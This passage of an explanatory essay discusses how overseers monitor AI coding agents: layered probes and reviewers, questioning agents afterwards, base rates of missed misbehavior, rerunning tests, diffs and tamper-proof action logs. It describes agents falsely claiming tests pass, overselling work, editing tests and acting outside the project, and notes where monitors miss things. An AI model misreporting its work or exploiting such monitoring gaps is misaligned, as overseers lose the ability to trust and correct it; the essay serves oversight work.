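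OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several such layers in the company's internal monitoring: activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and finally a response by people. Running the less demanding checks first makes sense because only flagged sessions need the more demanding ones. The probes also don't depend on what the model writes, so they become more valuable as chains of thought become less informative, though they can mislead in the ways described earlier.

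An overseer can also question the agent. OpenAI found that asking a model afterwards whether it had done anything questionable, with the earlier conversation still in its context, made monitoring more accurate. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the model wrote before replying, because the replies themselves revealed less. An overseer could limit this questioning to sessions that had already set off an alarm.

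A model can be harder to monitor without being more dangerous overall if its base rate of misbehavior is lower. In the example, 19 bad sessions go unnoticed. If a new model misbehaved half as often but the monitor caught only 80% of its bad sessions, 19 would again go unnoticed. OpenAI's two findings about Astra likewise have opposite effects on the number of unnoticed bad sessions, and which effect is larger depends on the actual rates. The comparison also assumes that undetected sessions are equally harmful, which might not be true of a model that could do more damage in each one.

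### What code adds to oversight

The clearest advantage of monitoring code is that a reviewer can repeat part of the work. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the reviewer can copy its program into a clean environment, restore the original tests and run them. The result doesn't depend on the agent's report or reasoning. The reviewer has no equivalent check when an agent says it has read 40 documents and summarised them fairly.

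Suppose a coding agent oversells its work in 180 of 10,000 sessions, which is Transluce's public rate, and falsely claims in all 180 that the tests pass. Rerunning the tests would catch all 180 false claims. It would also raise false alarms, because some tests fail at random, for instance when a server responds slowly. If that happened in 2% of the other 9,820 sessions, there would be 196 false alarms, more than the true ones. If the random failures are independent, rerunning the failed tests would cut the false alarms to about 4 and still catch all 180 false claims.

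Only some overselling is about test results. An agent might also exaggerate how thoroughly it investigated a bug or how easy its program will be to maintain, and tests don't check either claim.

The other advantage is the diff, which shows exactly which lines of the project's files changed. A reviewer can see whether an agent asked to repair one function also touched the tests or the login code. Simple rules, such as requiring a person's approval for every change to a test, can do part of this checking without a language model. These rules work equally well on a model that writes no chain of thought. For a large change, though, the diff may run to thousands of lines, which is of little help to a reviewer with ten minutes to read it.

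Both advantages apply only to the project's files and the behaviour that its tests cover. An agent with network access can also send messages, delete records in an outside database or upload files. These actions may not appear in the diff, and rerunning the tests won't reveal them. The overseer also needs a log of the agent's actions outside the project, stored where the agent can't change it, and permissions that limit what the agent can access.

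The harder judgements are about purpose, as they are for any other agent. A diff or a test can't show what a line of code is for, as with the backup script in the previous section. The agent's reasoning may be the only record of why it added the line.
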